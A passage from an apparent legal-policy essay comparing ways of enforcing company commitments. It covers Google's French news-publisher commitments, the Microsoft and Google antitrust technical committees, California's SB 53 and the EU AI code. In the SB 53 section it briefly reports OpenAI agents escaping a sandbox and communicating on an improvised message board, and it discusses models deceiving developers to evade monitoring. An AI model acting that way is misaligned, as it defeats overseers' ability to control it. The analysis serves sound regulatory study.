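The authority concluded that Google had broken four of its seven commitments (those on good-faith negotiation, data, the three-month offer and the separation of talks from other dealings) and its duty to cooperate with Accuracy. It fined Google €250 million, equal to about eight hours of the worldwide revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The legal maximum was 10% of that revenue, or €26.86 billion. The authority redacted the sums involved, so readers cannot tell whether the fine exceeded what Google had saved by underpaying publishers.

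Google agreed not to contest the breaches, though it did not admit guilt. In return, the authority kept the fine within a range settled in advance. Google also proposed corrective measures that it said would resolve the authority's concerns, including a French-speaking contact in Paris for the trustee and a promise to pay the trustee's invoices on time.

French law gives a company little room to argue that a commitment is harder to keep than it expected. The Paris appeal court has said that because companies offer commitments themselves, they must make sure from the start that they can carry them out. For example, in January 2023 Google asked to delay the first annual update by a month, citing US rules on disclosing financial data. The authority set the deadline at 48 hours after Google published its accounts. Under *Rufo*, a US judge would have considered whether circumstances had changed.

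### Press content in Bard

Google launched its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in France in July 2023. Google acknowledged to the investigators that some of the underlying model's training data came from press websites. Bard also used press content to answer questions, by sending a query to Google's search engine and composing a reply from the results. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*, Google had not told the publishers or the authority about either use. It had been collecting training data while negotiating the commitments.

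Until September 28, 2023, a publisher could keep its articles out of Bard only by blocking Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages. Doing so would also have removed its pages from Google's search results and news services, the uses for which it was seeking payment. The authority found that Google had broken its promise to keep the payment negotiations separate from other dealings. On that date, Google introduced a setting, Google-Extended, that let sites opt out of Bard alone, but it did not remove their articles from models Google had already trained. When investigators tested Bard on October 10, it still summarized news from the broadcaster TF1, which had opted out.

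The decision bases these findings on questionnaires, publishers' evidence and the investigators' own tests, and does not cite any trustee report on Bard. The trustee, Accuracy, was checking offers and data reports, so it had little reason to look at how Google trained its models. PwC's tests of Facebook's privacy routines had a similar gap.

*Google vs. Publishers*, an article by three lawyers in MediaLaws, calls the authority's reasoning strained because Bard did not exist when Google made the commitments, and their text excludes services that do not exist when a publisher requests talks. But the publisher can ask to include such a service, and the lawyers accept that it can do so only if it knows Google is using its content. That seems enough to support the finding on transparency. The authority did not decide whether the related right covers AI training or AI answers. Google did not contest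 the case, so nobody fully argued either question, and no court has yet tested the authority's view.

### Whether publishers' terms improved

The commitments made the calculation more favorable to publishers, at least on paper. Google promised to pay roughly as much for indirect revenue as for direct search revenue, or more. For example, if a €100 offer included €80 for direct search revenue and €5 for indirect revenue (invented figures), raising the indirect amount to €80 would bring the offer to €175. Google also agreed to drop the €100 minimum, use its own data instead of SimilarWeb's, and explain how it had calculated each offer. It would report headline-only results to publishers but still exclude those results from the payment.

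The data Google must supply have also improved. The current list, in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Annexe 1* (2026), took effect on March 31, 2026. It has 22 items and covers sections of a publisher's website with their own addresses, for which Google had previously failed to produce reports. It also includes the advertising revenue from up to six later searches in the same visit, which helps a publisher judge indirect revenue. What publishers receive remains confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the changes were worth.

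### AI summaries

On July 22, 2026, Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France. AI Overviews places an AI-written summary above the search links, and AI Mode is a search assistant that works like a chatbot. Google had extended AI Overviews to 200 countries by the end of May 2025, and Journal du Net's *L'Alliance de la presse d'information générale saisit l'Autorité de la concurrence* attributes the French delay to the negotiations over related rights. In a joint statement published by GESTE (2026), an online publishers' association, three trade groups also said the commitments had very likely delayed the launch by several months. If so, an agreement about payments had a considerable effect on when Google released a product. But the same groups complained that the launch came without real negotiations or significantly better guarantees.

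On August 11 APIG asked the authority to enforce the commitments. It said that Google had offered only an update to existing licenses, and that publishers' only alternative was a technical opt-out that would make them less visible. APIG cited the French media regulator's estimate that AI summaries reduce news sites' traffic by 33% to 38% in European countries that already have them (Cakirtekin 2026, *French newspaper alliance urges action against Google AI Overviews*).

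Google replied that it had changed its payment method to count press content shown in the two services, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026). It said that it had informed more than 450 French publishers in advance, that it was still negotiating, and that sites could choose whether to appear.

AI summaries are a harder case than Bard. Google announced the new use and offered a separate opt-out, both of which it had failed to do in 2023. The commitments require Google to negotiate when a publisher asks, but do not clearly require it to wait for an agreement before launching a service. They also allow innovations unless these harm publishers because of the negotiations, and Google can argue that AI summaries affect all websites alike. APIG may have a better argument under the 2019 law, which requires permission before use,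 but that depends on whether the related right covers AI answers.

The separate opt-out may also help newspapers less than it seems to. If a newspaper refuses to appear in the summaries, Google can still build them from other newspapers' articles, so the newspaper that refused may lose both the clicks and the payment. Publishers would have more bargaining power if they refused together. Since the law bases payment mainly on what Google earns, even a fair payment might not make up for the readers a newspaper loses.

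Publishers can ask for better information before the authority rules. The list of 22 items has no separate figures for AI Overviews or AI Mode, but a publisher in talks can request them, and Accuracy's opinion on the request would bind Google. Google and Accuracy also review the list every year, and changes normally take effect on February 1. A publisher that asks for talks now can argue that the negotiation covers the AI services because they existed at the date of its request.

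The commitments run out in July 2027 unless the authority renews them. The case that led to the 2024 fine took almost eight months from its opening, even though Google did not contest it. At that pace, a ruling on APIG's complaint would come around April 2027, and a contested case could outlast the commitments. The authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, has told journalists that the authority is looking at AI Overviews (MLex, *Google under scrutiny by French antitrust watchdog over AI Overviews*). On October 30, 2026, a coalition of French media publishers said it was filing a complaint about both services with the European Commission (Burnod, 2026, *Google AI Overview*).

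Renewal would extend the commitments until 2032, but they bind only Google. In July 2026, seven years after the law passed, the Autorité de la concurrence had to order Meta to negotiate in good faith too, according to its *Droits voisins* (2026). Publishers had accused Meta of trying to impose its own method of calculating payments while refusing to give them the information they needed.

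## Technical committees in the Microsoft and Google antitrust judgments

Google's French trustee, Accuracy, depended on Google for its evidence and learned of one important change by chance. In two antitrust cases, judges of the federal court in Washington, D.C., gave the supervisors far more access. Each judge appointed a *technical committee*, a small group of experts who can read the company's source code and question its engineers at the company's expense. Microsoft accepted its committee in a settlement that became a judgment in 2002. Judge Amit Mehta imposed Google's committee in December 2025 after two trials, so Google's duties under the judgment are not negotiated commitments. But they are the main current example of a court supervising a software company, and they extend to generative AI products such as Google's Gemini.

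### How Microsoft's committee worked

In 1998 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, in particular against Netscape's web browser. A trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. In 2001 an appeals court overturned the break-up order but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, and the Justice Department and nine of the states then settled. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) barred Microsoft from punishing PC makers for promoting rival software, with no admission by the company. The judgment was to last five years, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly could extend it by up to two years if Microsoft willfully and systematically violated it.

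The Microsoft committee had three members. The plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. They worked full-time on Microsoft's premises, with access to its books, systems, staff and source code, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, DOJ Reach Settlement*. A competitor could complain to the committee, to the plaintiffs or to a compliance officer inside Microsoft. The committee would investigate, give the compliance officer a chance to respond, and tell both sides what it thought Microsoft should fix.

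The Microsoft technical committee could not order a fix, and the settlement barred the plaintiffs from using its findings as evidence in court. That probably made Microsoft's engineers more open with the committee, but plaintiffs who wanted to punish a breach would have had to prove it again with other evidence.

Nine other states and the District of Columbia refused to settle and went to trial over the remedy. They asked for a special master, a court officer to handle complaints. As eWeek's *Judge Goes Easy on Microsoft* reports, Kollar-Kotelly refused and left them to set up their own enforcement committee, which also had access to the source code. The judgment in their case required a board committee of at least three directors who had never worked for Microsoft. The company set it up that November (Microsoft, 2002).

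### Eight and a half years instead of five

The hardest part of the settlement to carry out was the requirement that Microsoft license its *communications protocols*, the rules by which Windows PCs exchange data with Microsoft's server software. Rivals needed the licenses, and accurate documents, to build servers that worked as well with Windows as Microsoft's own. The committee's engineers tested the documents against the software and found so many errors and gaps that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite them and to accept two more years of supervision for this part of the judgment.

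Kollar-Kotelly followed the work through hearings and regular joint status reports, which included counts of the unresolved errors. In January 2008 she also extended most of the remaining terms, at the request of a group of states and against the advice of the Justice Department. She did so because nobody had foreseen such a long delay, the kind of change recognized in *Rufo*, and not as a punishment. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) extended supervision again, and the supervision ended in May 2011.

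Supporters can point to the browser market, where Internet Explorer's share of users fell from more than 90% in 2002 to about half in 2011. PC makers were free to install other browsers, and Google, which released Chrome in 2008, probably benefited. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls Microsoft's committee instrumental to successful remedies. One contributor works for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that would gain from a strong committee overseeing Google.

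Critics can reply that Windows still ran about nine in ten PCs in 2011. Rivals waited years for usable documents, and by then much of the competition had moved to websites and phones. The European Commission was also forcing Microsoft to disclose protocols, so the disclosure was not due to the American judgment alone. Firefox and Chrome may have won users mainly because people preferred them. It is hard to know whether Microsoft would have blocked them if nobody had been supervising it.

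The documentation dispute is better evidence that the committee itself was useful. A lawyer who compared thousands of pages of documentation with the judgment might have concluded that Microsoft had complied, but engineers who tried to use the documentation could tell that it was wrong. Even after the errors were found, rivals had to wait for Microsoft to write correct documentation.

### What Google has to do

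In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads that appear beside search results. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) regulates Google's conduct instead. The judgment took effect on February 3, 2026, and lasts six years.

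Google can still pay to be the default, but it cannot pay a phone maker or wireless carrier to keep rival search engines, browsers or generative AI products off its devices. It cannot make a license for its app store depend on installing Gemini. A deal to distribute Google's search app, Chrome or a Google AI product can last no more than a year. A deal with Apple or a browser maker must leave the partner free to promote competing search engines and AI products.

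The judgment also requires Google to help *qualified competitors*, which are companies that meet data security standards, accept audits, show a plan to invest and compete in search or search ads, and pose no national security risk. An AI company that meets these conditions can use data from Google in its own chatbot.

| Area | What Google must do | Committee's part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
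| Distribution deals | Keep to the limits on exclusivity, bundling and length | Monitors compliance and investigates complaints | Judge, if a plaintiff goes to court |
| Web index | Give each qualified competitor a list of indexed pages with crawl dates and spam scores | Recommends the security standards and audits the recipients | Plaintiffs certify the recipients |
| User data | Share, at least twice, the data behind two systems used in search | Advises on privacy safeguards and on how often Google must share | Plaintiffs on safeguards, judge on frequency |
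| Search results | Supply results for up to 40% of a competitor's US queries in the first year, then fewer | Helps draft the license and reviews the competitor's usage | Judge sets the pace of the reduction |
| Text ads | Supply ads and report changes to the ad auction | Helps draft the license and advises on which changes to report | Judge, on the plaintiffs' proposal |

The committee therefore supervises Google's rivals too. Google charges them only the marginal cost of supplying the data and does not have to share its algorithms.

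Critics mostly object to what Mehta left out. *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* (Cooper, 2025) argues that the remedies do not meaningfully address the default payments at the center of the case. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Mehta accepted that nobody could outbid Google for the default position. If so, Google will win that position again every year under the one-year limit on default contracts, and the outcome depends on the data and search results it must share. But Mehta has said he is prepared to revisit a payment ban if competition does not recover, which gives the plaintiffs some leverage over Google that they would lack in a settlement without continuing supervision.

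Sharma also reports that soon after the judgment Apple signed a multi-year deal to build Gemini into Siri. It is unclear whether the one-year limit applies to this deal, because the limit covers AI products that Google offers, and Google could argue that Siri is Apple's product even if a Google model supplies the answers. Plaintiffs obtained a recent Google contract and were reviewing it in May but did not name the other party.

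### The committee's powers over Google

The Google committee has five members with expertise in fields such as software, AI, economics and privacy. The Justice Department chose one member, a group of states led by Colorado chose another, and Google chose a third. A majority of those three then chose the other two, so the plaintiffs' two appointees could have filled both seats without Google's agreement. In the Microsoft case, by contrast, the company's appointee helped choose the only remaining member.

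Members of Google's technical committee can interview any Google employee, copy any document, and use any system that Google staff can use. They can "study, interrogate, and interact with" the source code and algorithms. They report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years, and must tell the plaintiffs immediately if they suspect a breach or an attempt to evade the judgment. A court can consider their reports as evidence against Google in enforcement proceedings, although members cannot be required to testify. The findings of Microsoft's committee could not be used as evidence, which was its main weakness.

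The judgment's payment terms would have helped Accuracy, which Google paid late. Google violates the judgment if it does not promptly pay the committee's costs. If it thinks a bill is unreasonable, it has ten days to object, must put the disputed money in escrow, and must prove its case to the judge.

Another term protects competitors that buy Google's text ads. Before acting against one for breach of contract, Google must warn the plaintiffs. If they object and go to court, Google has to wait at least two weeks, and longer if the judge intervenes. The initial delay is self-executing, since it starts when the plaintiffs file and needs no ruling.

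Only the plaintiffs can enforce the Google judgment. Competitors can only complain, and Google has thirty days to resolve or reject a complaint sent to its compliance officer. The technical committee can investigate complaints and propose a cure, but it cannot impose one. Enforcement therefore depends on the plaintiffs' willingness to go to court. The judgment is better protected against a change of administration than an FTC order, because the states can enforce it themselves after consulting the Justice Department. A new administration also could not cancel it alone, the way the FTC cancelled Rytr's order, because ending it early by notice requires the agreement of the Justice Department, the Colorado group's enforcement committee and Google.

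### The first year

Google's limits on distribution deals applied from February 3, 2026, and by the end of that month its lawyers said it had complied. The rest of the judgment has been slow to take effect. It called for a full technical committee within sixty days. MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reports that Mehta appointed the first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, on January 21. But they could not start until they had signed contracts, and Google and the plaintiffs disagreed about the workload and the pay. According to PYMNTS, the plaintiffs wanted full-time members with salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives, which Google opposed.

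The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), dated May 4, describes the early stages of compliance. The committee's three members began work on March 30. Google sent its first draft of the source code access agreement on April 14, 130 days after the judgment, and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it three weeks later. On April 2 the plaintiffs had forwarded a request for advice on security standards and an interview with a knowledgeable employee, and Google had still not provided either. The plaintiffs also rejected Google's first choice of compliance officer and approved its second in late March.

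Some of this delay was not Google's fault. The committee had to create a legal entity, hire staff and search the whole country for its last two members. According to Courthouse News, these were Dirk Bergemann, a Yale economist, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive. Mehta had assumed that preparations would take a year when he set the six-year term.

The delay still matters to competitors. In May the plaintiffs expected them to get data and search results in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. A competitor's license to use Google's results lasts five years from signing, so unless the court extends the judgment, any license signed after February 3, 2027, will outlast it. After the judgment expires, the competitor would still have a contract with Google but could no longer complain to the committee.

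Recruiting is another difficulty. For a year after leaving, members and staff cannot work for Google or its competitors without permission. In August the two sides proposed a list of companies that would automatically count as competitors. The list, in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), includes Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and SpaceXAI. The employment restriction reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it rules out many of the best jobs for an engineer who understands search and AI. The committee had asked for clearer rules on later employment and for protection against having to testify about its work.

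Preparations were still dragging on by late October, and Mehta expressed concern about the delays at a hearing (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google had meanwhile complained that the plaintiffs were demanding measures beyond what he had ordered. Both complaints may be justified. The judgment leaves many details to later proposals, and each proposal gives the plaintiffs a chance to ask for more and Google a chance to object.

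In November the committee told Mehta that Google could share search results with generative AI companies while blocking *grounding*, in which a model bases its answers on documents retrieved for it (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). A judge would have had trouble settling this by comparing the arguments of the two sides' lawyers.

### What access to code can show

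Google must share the user data that trains RankEmbed, a model it uses in search. An outside assessor, like PwC at Facebook, would check Google's procedure on a sample of cases. The technical committee can read the program that trains the model, list the data it uses, and compare that list with the files a competitor received. If a filter left out every search made on a certain kind of phone, a sample might miss it, but the committee could find it in the code.

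The committee can also test promises of equal treatment. Google must supply search results to qualified competitors as fast and as reliably as it does to its other customers. The committee could send the same thousand searches through the services for each group and compare response times. It could also check the logging code to see whether Google keeps competitors' queries longer than the judgment allows.

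The code that Google shows the committee might differ from the code it runs, so the right to use live systems may matter as much as the right to read code. A ranking model consists largely of numbers learned from data, and nobody can tell from reading them why a website has dropped down the results, so the committee would have to run experiments. The committee could also learn little from code about why Apple chose Google or what Google's executives intended.

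A committee with these powers over OpenAI could have found out whether the monitoring was running during the company's hacking tests. But like any auditor of AI companies, it would have had no agreed standard for judging whether the monitoring was good enough.

### Secrecy and one judge's attention

The public gets little of this information. The committee's reports are highly confidential, and members cannot make public statements about their work. If they found a serious breach and the plaintiffs did nothing, they could not tell the press or, it seems, take the matter to the judge themselves. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions about Anthropic. The committee probably could not get access to source code without this secrecy, since Google would have strong grounds to resist.

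Competitors also worry about what Google can learn from the committee. Google wanted its lawyers to receive automatically all outside companies' submissions that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29, Mehta limited this to information that the committee had relied on, because companies that expected Google to see everything might share less. The Colorado group wanted to keep competitors' business plans from Google's lawyers unless the judge had examined a plan and ordered its disclosure. Mehta instead let Google request a plan that it believes in good faith it needs, and he will rule on any dispute. He also ruled that if a company does not answer a request to let more people at Google see its information, they can see it, so a small competitor that overlooks a request could lose some of its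 protection.

Google has a legitimate interest in knowing how the committee reaches decisions that affect its business. In June, Mehta agreed that Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that future disputes would be quick to resolve, according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

These disputes take up the judge's time. Mehta held at least four hearings between April and October, and he still has to decide how often Google must share user data and how fast the 40% limit falls. He is well placed to do this because he heard the evidence at both trials, so Fiss's worry about judges who inherit a settlement does not apply. A new judge would have the written findings but would need time to learn how search works. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema also ordered six years of oversight by a technical committee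 and a compliance monitor, in a separate case about Google's advertising technology (Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026)).

Both sides have appealed Mehta's decisions. Google argues that it earned the dominant position the government is attacking (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026). The plaintiffs want to preserve the finding that Google broke the law but overturn the decision letting it continue sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states say Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Koenig,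 *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, 2026).

Google also asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. He refused in May because the sharing was still months away, and he doubted the plaintiffs' "rosy estimate" of when it would start. But the plaintiffs must give him 45 days' notice before Google shares any data, and Google can then ask again. If the appeals court overturns the finding that Google broke the law, the judgment will lose its basis, possibly before any competitor has received data.

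## Laws that make a developer's own commitments binding: California and the European Union

The US government had to win in court before a judge would put experts inside Google. California and the European Union have passed laws that name an enforcer in advance. Under California's SB 53, each large AI developer writes its own safety rules, and the state attorney general can sue it for breaking them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers can sign a code of practice, which they helped to negotiate, to show that they are meeting the Act's duties. Only the EU code is strictly a negotiated commitment, since each developer writes its California rules alone. But both laws give an official the power to act when a company breaks its commitments, which the White House pledges did not.

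### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It requires major developers to publish safety frameworks. According to a finding in the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, the major developers were already doing this voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough.

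The law covers *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that trains an equally powerful model but earns $400 million must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not need a safety framework and is not subject to the penalty clause.

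California's law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has become dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects model weights, and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not set the danger thresholds or require outside assessment. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry.

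The law also requires regular disclosures.

| Document | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model, summarizing risk assessments and their results | By the model's release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
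| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office, in confidence |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

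The definition of a *critical safety incident* is narrow, and the law might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, the best-known loss of control of 2026. Two of the four kinds of incident involve death or injury, and the attack apparently injured nobody. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and used an improvised message board, but lawyers could argue about whether that was deception.

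Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but a different office has the power to sue. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and can choose whether to pass them to other state agencies. The public cannot get the reports through records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

Employees have a more direct route to the enforcer. The law protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law. If a company fires such a person and they show that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, and the court can make it pay their legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update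 their directors on it every quarter. But an engineer on another team who noticed the message board might not count as "responsible" for such risks and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. If the attorney general detected 60% of breaches and acted on 60% of those, like the readier enforcer in the earlier deterrence table, the expected penalty for one violation would be at most $360,000. A company that would gain more than this by skipping a promised test has a financial reason to skip it, unless the publicity would cost it more. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a court might also count several.

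SB 53 does not mention court orders to stop a release. The attorney general would have to seek one under another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law, which was the basis of one of California's claims against OpenAI in November 2026.

### The European code of practice

The EU took on more of the drafting than California did. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk," must also assess and reduce serious dangers. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups.

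According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one working group handled transparency and copyright, and three others handled safety, covering risk assessment, technical mitigation, and governance inside companies. The safety rules apply only to models with systemic risk. The drafters revised the third draft in light of comments on the second, and the final code appeared in July 2025. A company could decline to sign the code but could not remove a clause on its own.

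By August 2025 most of the leading Western developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that signs the code can point to it as evidence that it meets the Act's duties. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, has the same duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must take promises made under the code into account when it sets a fine, but it can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not for breaking the code as such. In California, by contrast, a company breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework, even if its conduct is otherwise legal.

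### The Commission's powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Through its AI Office, the Commission can now demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, which is enough to affect its decision about whether to skip a test.

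National regulators enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). So for these models the EU, like California, relies on a single enforcer. The Commission's AI Office is better placed to detect a breach than California's attorney general under SB 53, because it can test the model itself.

Article 93 is the provision closest to a negotiated agreement. If a company breaks its duties or its model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to comply, to reduce the risk, or in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission does so, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for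 action.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, the model for the French authority's decision on Google and news publishers. The Commission would have similar leverage, and the threat of a recall might well worry a developer more than a fine. But the resulting promise might not cover the developer's next product, just as Google's commitments did not mention its chatbot. The AI Act does not provide for a monitoring trustee or arbitration, so the AI Office would have to ask for them in the dialogue or do the checking itself.

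When a company has made a binding commitment, the Commission might still have to request the promised step as a formal measure before it could fine the company for not taking it. In the version adopted in 2024, the Act's grounds for a fine include failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, but do not separately mention breaking a commitment.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 93 remains in the amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 93* reproduces as of July 27. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on the planned date, and by early December it had held them for four months. Even the French authority's uncontested case against Google took longer than that, so a Commission fine by then would have been unusually quick.

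### Whether enforceable promises shrink

The main worry about such laws is that companies will promise less if they can be punished for breaking their promises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a promise to run an extra test before each release earns a company $200,000 a year in goodwill, and that the company expects to break it by accident once every two years. If the promise is only a pledge on a website, breaking it costs almost nothing. Under SB 53, with the full $1 million penalty and the readier enforcer, who has a 36% chance of penalizing a breach, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.36 × $1 million = $180,000 a year. That is slightly less than the goodwill is worth, so the company keeps the promise in its framework. If the legislature doubled the penalty, the expected cost would rise to $360,000 a year and the company would delete the promise.

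A larger penalty makes a company more careful about the promises in its framework but also more reluctant to make them. SB 53 does little to prevent a company from deleting promises. The company can do so without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. The EU code is harder to shrink because a company cannot rewrite a chapter, although it can refuse a whole one, as xAI did with two.

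OpenAI provides the best test so far. Since 2023 it has used its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, to decide when a model is safe to release. On May 28, 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and declared it to be both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the EU code. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that rated OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, calls the second document a watered-down version of the first. The table lists the coalition's main points and one difference that favors the newer document.

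| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capabilities | Stop further development | Do not deploy a model until its remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside experts | Work with them on evaluations and on stress tests of safeguards | "May solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations |
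| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases," for the risk of evading oversight |
| Loss of human control | No assessment | One of four risk categories, with three tiers |

The coalition is largely right about the weaker wording. The new framework's provisions on internal models may even fall short of SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives evading oversight only as an example. The difference on stopping development is a little smaller than the coalition suggests. The new framework allows OpenAI to approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that OpenAI needs some justification to continue, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping.

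The table's last row is evidence against the worry. SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, and the EU code requires signatories to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI's newer framework covers all four. The company promised to cover subjects that a law or a negotiated code named and that its voluntary policy did not assess. The commitment is tentative, though, since OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and its approach to manipulation as being at an early stage.

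OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including through practices the law does not require. The newer framework explains how OpenAI's practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI says the two need different definitions because the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing risk and does not depend on how much computing power went into a model. This is a reasonable case for two documents. A company limited to one might publish only the legal minimum, whereas OpenAI can keep experimenting with stricter rules without risking a fine if it breaks them.

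The Preparedness Framework still has some influence. When OpenAI's Astra model approached the "critical" level for hacking in August 2026, the company paused some of its training and evaluation. But OpenAI had left the safeguards for critical models to a later update, and it classified Astra as critical before writing that update. Not For Private Gain concluded in September that the company was improvising its precautions. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, but 17 months after the last revision the document still did not describe the company's new corporate structure. Under the newer, binding framework, a missed annual review could lead to a penalty.

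SB 53 still gives the older document some legal force. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it knew it was not, the attorney general could sue over the statement, but not over the breach itself.

### Two sets of allegations

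The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 under each document. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as a high risk, and the Preparedness Framework required safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said these safeguards appeared to be missing.

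OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It also admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. A developer that writes its own rules can thus also reinterpret them, and a court would have to decide whether a clarification published with a model can apply to that model's release. Three months later OpenAI published the newer framework. Given the timing, the dispute may have influenced it, but the EU code's requirements could also explain it.

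*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the second set of allegations, made in September, when the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. The newer framework sorts risks into tiers, but OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, but these did not cover loss of control. "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, and the law only requires companies to follow the rules they choose.

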